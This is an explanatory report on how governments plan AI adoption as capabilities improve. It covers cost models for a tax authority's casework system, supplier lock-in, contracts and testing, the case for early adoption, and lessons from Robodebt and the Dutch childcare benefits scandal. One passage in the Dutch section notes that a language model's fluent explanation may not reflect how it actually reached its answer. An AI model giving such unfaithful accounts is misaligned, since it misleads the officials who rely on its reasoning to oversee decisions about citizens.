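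Trainees in firms, like junior officials, may lose to AI the simple tasks from which they learn. The British alliance on early careers is supposed to find ways to address this. It won't be able to report whether firms that receive adoption grants hire fewer trainees unless somebody collects the figures. The government could do so by requiring firms to report their trainee hiring as a condition of the grant.

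## Planning adoption for AI that keeps improving

A small firm that pays for AI by the month can switch to a better product the next month. Government departments take longer to start and commit themselves for longer. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that some contracts take two years to award, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The officials said that, at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation.

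### How eighteen months changes a plan

Suppose the tax authority needs 18 months to buy and build its casework system. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the rate METR measured for models from 2019 to 2025, that length will grow about sixfold in 18 months (2^(18/7)). If it doubles every four months, close to METR's rate for models since 2023, it will grow about 23-fold (2^(18/4)).

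METR measured software tasks, so the authority should start from its own casework. Suppose a pilot finds that today's best model is accurate enough on cases that take a caseworker up to 20 minutes. The authority's 60 caseworkers each spend 1,500 hours a year on cases.

| Type of case | Cases a year | Time per case | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60,000 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 1 hour | 20 |
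| Complex | 10,000 | 4.5 hours | 30 |

Suppose also that a person checks every case the system handles, and that each check takes a quarter of the time the case used to take. A caseworker costs £50,000 a year and the system costs £600,000 a year to run. The next table shows the authority's position when the system launches.

| | No progress on tax cases | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
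|---|---|---|---|
| Longest case the system can handle | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Share of cases | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Caseworkers still needed | 52.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Yearly saving after running costs | −£225,000 | £525,000 | £1.65 million |

An authority buying AI to handle appeals would be safer specifying the result it needs, such as the share of decisions that must be correct, with the option to start using AI for each type of case once a model passes a test on it. If it expected no progress in AI, it would specify a tool for simple cases and pay for software to route everything else to people. If it counted on the fastest progress, it would order a system that decides every appeal.

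The business case ranges from a loss to a large saving, so a single forecast would hide the main risk. Savings also grow more slowly than capability. A 23-fold increase in the length of tasks the system can complete frees only six times as many posts, because the system could already do the simple cases and people still have to check its work.

The authority can use normal turnover to reduce its staff. If 10% of caseworkers leave each year, about nine will go during the 18 months. Filling those posts with temporary staff would keep the team at 60 until the system opens. The authority could then cut the team to the 52 or 53 people it needs in the worst case without dismissing any permanent staff.

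### Adopting now, waiting or adopting in stages

The authority could buy a full system now, wait two years for better models, or start with a small part of the work. Over five years, the first two options are worth:

Adopt now = b × 2 + B × 3 − C − R

Wait = B × 3 − C − L

Here b is the yearly benefit of a system built on today's models, B is the yearly benefit of one built two years from now, and C is the cost of building a system. R is the extra cost of replacing the early system, and L is what the authority loses by starting later with inexperienced staff and unprepared data.

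Suppose b is £300,000, B is £1 million, C is £1 million, R is £900,000 and L is £500,000. Adopting now is then worth £1.7 million and waiting £1.5 million. B and C appear in both formulas, so adopting now beats waiting whenever two years of early benefit plus the value of experience exceed the cost of replacement (2b + L > R).

If the authority adopts in stages, it first spends £200,000 on a small system that brings in £100,000 a year. It discards that system after two years and builds the full one. Staff have learned most of what they need by then, so only £100,000 of L remains. This option is worth £1.9 million. The table shows how the ranking changes under other assumptions.

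| Situation | Adopt now | Wait | Adopt in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | £1.7 million | £1.5 million | £1.9 million |
| Replacement costs only £200,000 | £2.4 million | £1.5 million | £1.9 million |
| No benefit today and nothing useful to learn | £1.1 million | £2.0 million | £1.8 million |
| Better models never arrive | £0.5 million | £0 | £0.3 million |

Adopting fully now is best if replacement costs less than £700,000, as it probably would for a chat assistant that staff use through a browser. Waiting is best when today's models can't do the job and staff would learn little from practising with them. Adopting in stages is best when replacement is expensive and experience is valuable, which is probably true of most casework. In the last row, an authority that waited would build nothing, and one that had started small would keep its small system.

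These figures leave out harm to taxpayers, which could outweigh all the others. They are also based on the assumption that the authority will replace the early system.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much. In the example, a new system would bring in £700,000 a year more than the old one for three years, or £2.1 million in total. If replacement cost more than that, the authority would do better to keep the old system, which would be worth only £0.5 million over the five years. Replacement costs rise when a supplier holds the data in its own format, when engineers have tuned every instruction to one model, or when other systems depend on that model.

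The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how long switching AI models can take. Even with a huge budget and the president's backing, the department needed about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. President Trump's February order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out the company's products (Fortune, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Citing the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that the department missed its end-of-August target because several of its systems contained Claude, and that it had stopped using the model by early October.

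Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. He also said that troops preferred some of the replacements, but his claim is weak evidence because his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

A simpler system can switch models faster and still end up with a worse one. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older model, and the chatbot's information then ended at May 2024, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. A department that has already tested a second model can avoid choosing a replacement in a hurry.

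### Contracts and designs that allow for new models

Short contracts limit how long a department has to live with a bad choice. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the US Transportation Department, says six-month-old market research is out of date by the time officials write a contract. He uses existing government-wide contracts to order work in fixed-price, six-month stages, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. This works because the main contract is already in place, and the department would be worse off if it had to run a two-year competition for each stage.

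Existing contracts can also lack important terms. GAO found that the US disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to get a planning tool in time, but could not then require the supplier to keep testing it. Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse images, gave small contracts to several suppliers before making larger commitments, and delivers improvements in 90-day stages. Its early contracts did not specify in enough detail what the AI had to do, so officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Officials have since added performance requirements.

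A contract should also let the department change models without replacing the rest of the system. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told its technology office to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. It also told programme managers to insist on designs that let another company replace individual parts.

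Thirty days leaves little time for testing, but the memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That is a poor rule for a system that decides penalties, though it may suit software that summarises supply reports.

One official's account suggests that the Pentagon could meet its 30-day target and still get little from new models. The official estimated, in comments to Vincent, that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because the military's platform did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.

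Civilian agencies have similar guidance on avoiding lock-in. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House memo on buying AI, tells them to pay attention to whether they can move their data and connect other products. According to JD Supra, calls for bids should also cover the transfer of knowledge, data and models, and handover should begin as soon as an agency decides not to extend a contract. Agencies need these terms at the start, because a supplier about to lose a customer has little reason to agree to them.

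A department needs its own test to know whether a new model is better. The tax authority could run every new model on a sealed set of 400 old cases. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so the test would catch a large drop but could miss a small one. GSA repeatedly tests the models on its USAi platform. GSA officials told GAO they need the results to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

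Britain's GOV.UK Chat shows why a department should measure more than accuracy. Between two public pilots, newer models and the team's own improvements raised accuracy from 76% to 90%, but the average reply slowed to 10.7 seconds, which users found too long, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*. The team had focused its retesting on what had changed. It reviewed answers to 1,338 questions and asked 144 people to compare four reply speeds, the Government Digital Service reported. The results made the team confident enough to start widening access, according to the agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

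Departments can prepare data and procedures before they choose a model, and most of that work remains useful whichever model they buy. The Department of War memo gave military branches 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data. FEMA neglected this kind of preparation and could not share a tool's damage assessments with state governments, because it had not secured the rights. Britain's technology ministry closed four AI pilots, including the document assistant Redbox, while prioritising the replacement of ageing systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*.

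Britain's Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, a tool it had spent two years adapting for staff who handle sensitive material (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). A department could apply the same reasoning elsewhere by renting general features, which commercial products soon match, and maintaining only the parts that depend on its own work.

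A department can use reviews tied to AI capability to decide when to expand, replace or stop a system. The tax authority could review its contract every six months and whenever a model passes its test for medium cases. The US veterans' department stopped one suicide prevention tool in 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. But officials did not record what they had learned, although the department had several similar projects. GAO studied purchases at four agencies in depth, and none of them systematically collected such lessons.

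A retraining plan should follow the same review points. Once the system passes the test for simple cases, the authority could start teaching those caseworkers to handle medium ones, and later to check the system's decisions. Some managers make staff practise using AI. One Pentagon official will not look at work that the team has not run through AI at least once. This requirement costs little, but staff can comply without learning to recognise when the AI is wrong.

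Most of this evidence comes from officials describing their own projects. GAO looked at 13 purchases chosen for variety, so it could not show whether agencies that used these methods got better results than others.

### The case for starting early

In an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Vaintrob argues that steady adoption is safer than a late rush. Agencies that start early have time to train staff, test systems and build safeguards. Those that fall behind still face growing pressure to automate, and after a crisis or a change of political priorities they may skip some of that preparation. By then AI systems will probably be more capable and more dangerous to deploy without testing. Fewer companies may be selling them, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

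Vaintrob also argues that a government needs AI to stay competent. Regulators without it may be unable to follow what AI companies are doing, and groups that adopt it faster could gain political power. Power within government could also shift towards the few agencies that use AI well.

The essay also treats haste as dangerous. An agency might deploy a system that fails in unexpected ways, or become so dependent on a supplier that it can no longer oversee that supplier. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could also influence its decisions. Vaintrob therefore recommends measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, fixing data and automating safeguards. The essay also proposes standby teams of experts for a sudden rush, and backup plans that include staff who can take over if a system fails.

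Critics replied that the essay offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. They argued that officials who depend on AI may become reluctant to restrict it, and that governments regulate AI poorly because they lack the will, not the competence. They also doubted that outside emergency teams would save much time, since agencies would still have to approve and buy whatever the teams had prepared. Vaintrob answered that governments need both will and competence, and that suppliers would have more influence over a government with no expertise of its own.

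The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence that a government can depend on an AI supplier and still confront it, since the department relied heavily on Claude. But the dispute was about the military's freedom to use AI, and a government might be more hesitant to impose safety rules that could leave it without a useful tool.

When a department compares adopting AI now with waiting, it can also count the risk of having to rush later. If waiting carries a 20% chance of a hurried purchase that costs an extra £2 million, the value of waiting falls by £400,000. Nobody has measured either figure, and adopting early could also cause expensive mistakes. The argument for acting early is strongest for staff skills and data, which a department cannot acquire quickly in an emergency. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar case for building the capacity to regulate AI before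 governments know which rules they need.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia and the Netherlands both used automation in ways that harmed many people, and both cases support caution. In 2016, after a pilot, Australia's welfare agency fully launched the debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with yearly figures from the tax office. Where details were missing, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

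Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, including the months when she had no work, to get A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that the agency had overpaid her. She would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, but the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it before it began repaying the money. Families told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to relatives' suicides. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging income might be unlawful, but the government went ahead and counted the expected savings in its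 May 2015 budget.

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or unfairly made them repay childcare benefits. From 2013, it gave applications risk scores using a model that learned from past cases. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for those scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Human investigators also targeted all parents who used certain childcare agencies.

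People made the decisions that caused most of the harm. Until 2019, the highest administrative court upheld a strict reading of the law under which a parent could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Neither country used anything like today's language models. A modern model could read the student's payslips and might notice that she had worked for only half the year. But the debt would still have been unlawful, and the Dutch repayment rule would have been just as harsh. The Dutch risk model is closer to present AI, because officials had to act on a score they could not explain. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer, so officials might trust it too readily.

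Current AI could also make mistakes harder to correct. Robodebt applied the same faulty method to everyone, which helped the government identify the people it had to repay. A department that changes models every few months may wrong different people with each version.

The agency behind Robodebt ran a pilot and ignored its legal advice, so moving slowly would not have been enough to prevent the scandal. A limit on the number of cases would have reduced the harm. An agency that sends 20,000 letters a week and waits three months for the first appeal results will have sent about 260,000 letters before it sees them. The tax authority could restrict a new system to a few hundred cases until it has reviewed the outcomes. These scandals are a much weaker argument against tools that search documents or draft letters for staff to check. They also can't show how often automation fails, because they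 are famous for having gone wrong.

### When better AI arrives late

A department can also plan for abilities that AI doesn't yet have. In 2012 MD Anderson, a public cancer hospital in Texas, began building a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, which had recently beaten human champions on a television quiz show. The hospital had spent about $62 million by the time it put the project on hold in 2016, and had not used the adviser to treat patients. University auditors found that the adviser did not work with the hospital's new records system. Medical AI has since become far better, but too late for the hospital to benefit from what it spent.

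A tool that works in tests can also perform poorly elsewhere. FEMA officials told GAO that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. Price can also be an obstacle, as when the US Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

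Staff cuts are the hardest mistake to reverse. Suppose the tax authority expects AI to improve at the seven-month rate and cuts its team to 37 or 38 before the system opens. If the system can then handle only simple cases, the authority will be about 15 caseworkers short. Those 15 would have done 22,500 hours of work a year, enough for three-quarters of the medium cases, and replacements would need time to learn tax law. Keeping the 15 for an extra year would cost £750,000. During that year they could work through old appeals and build the set of test cases.
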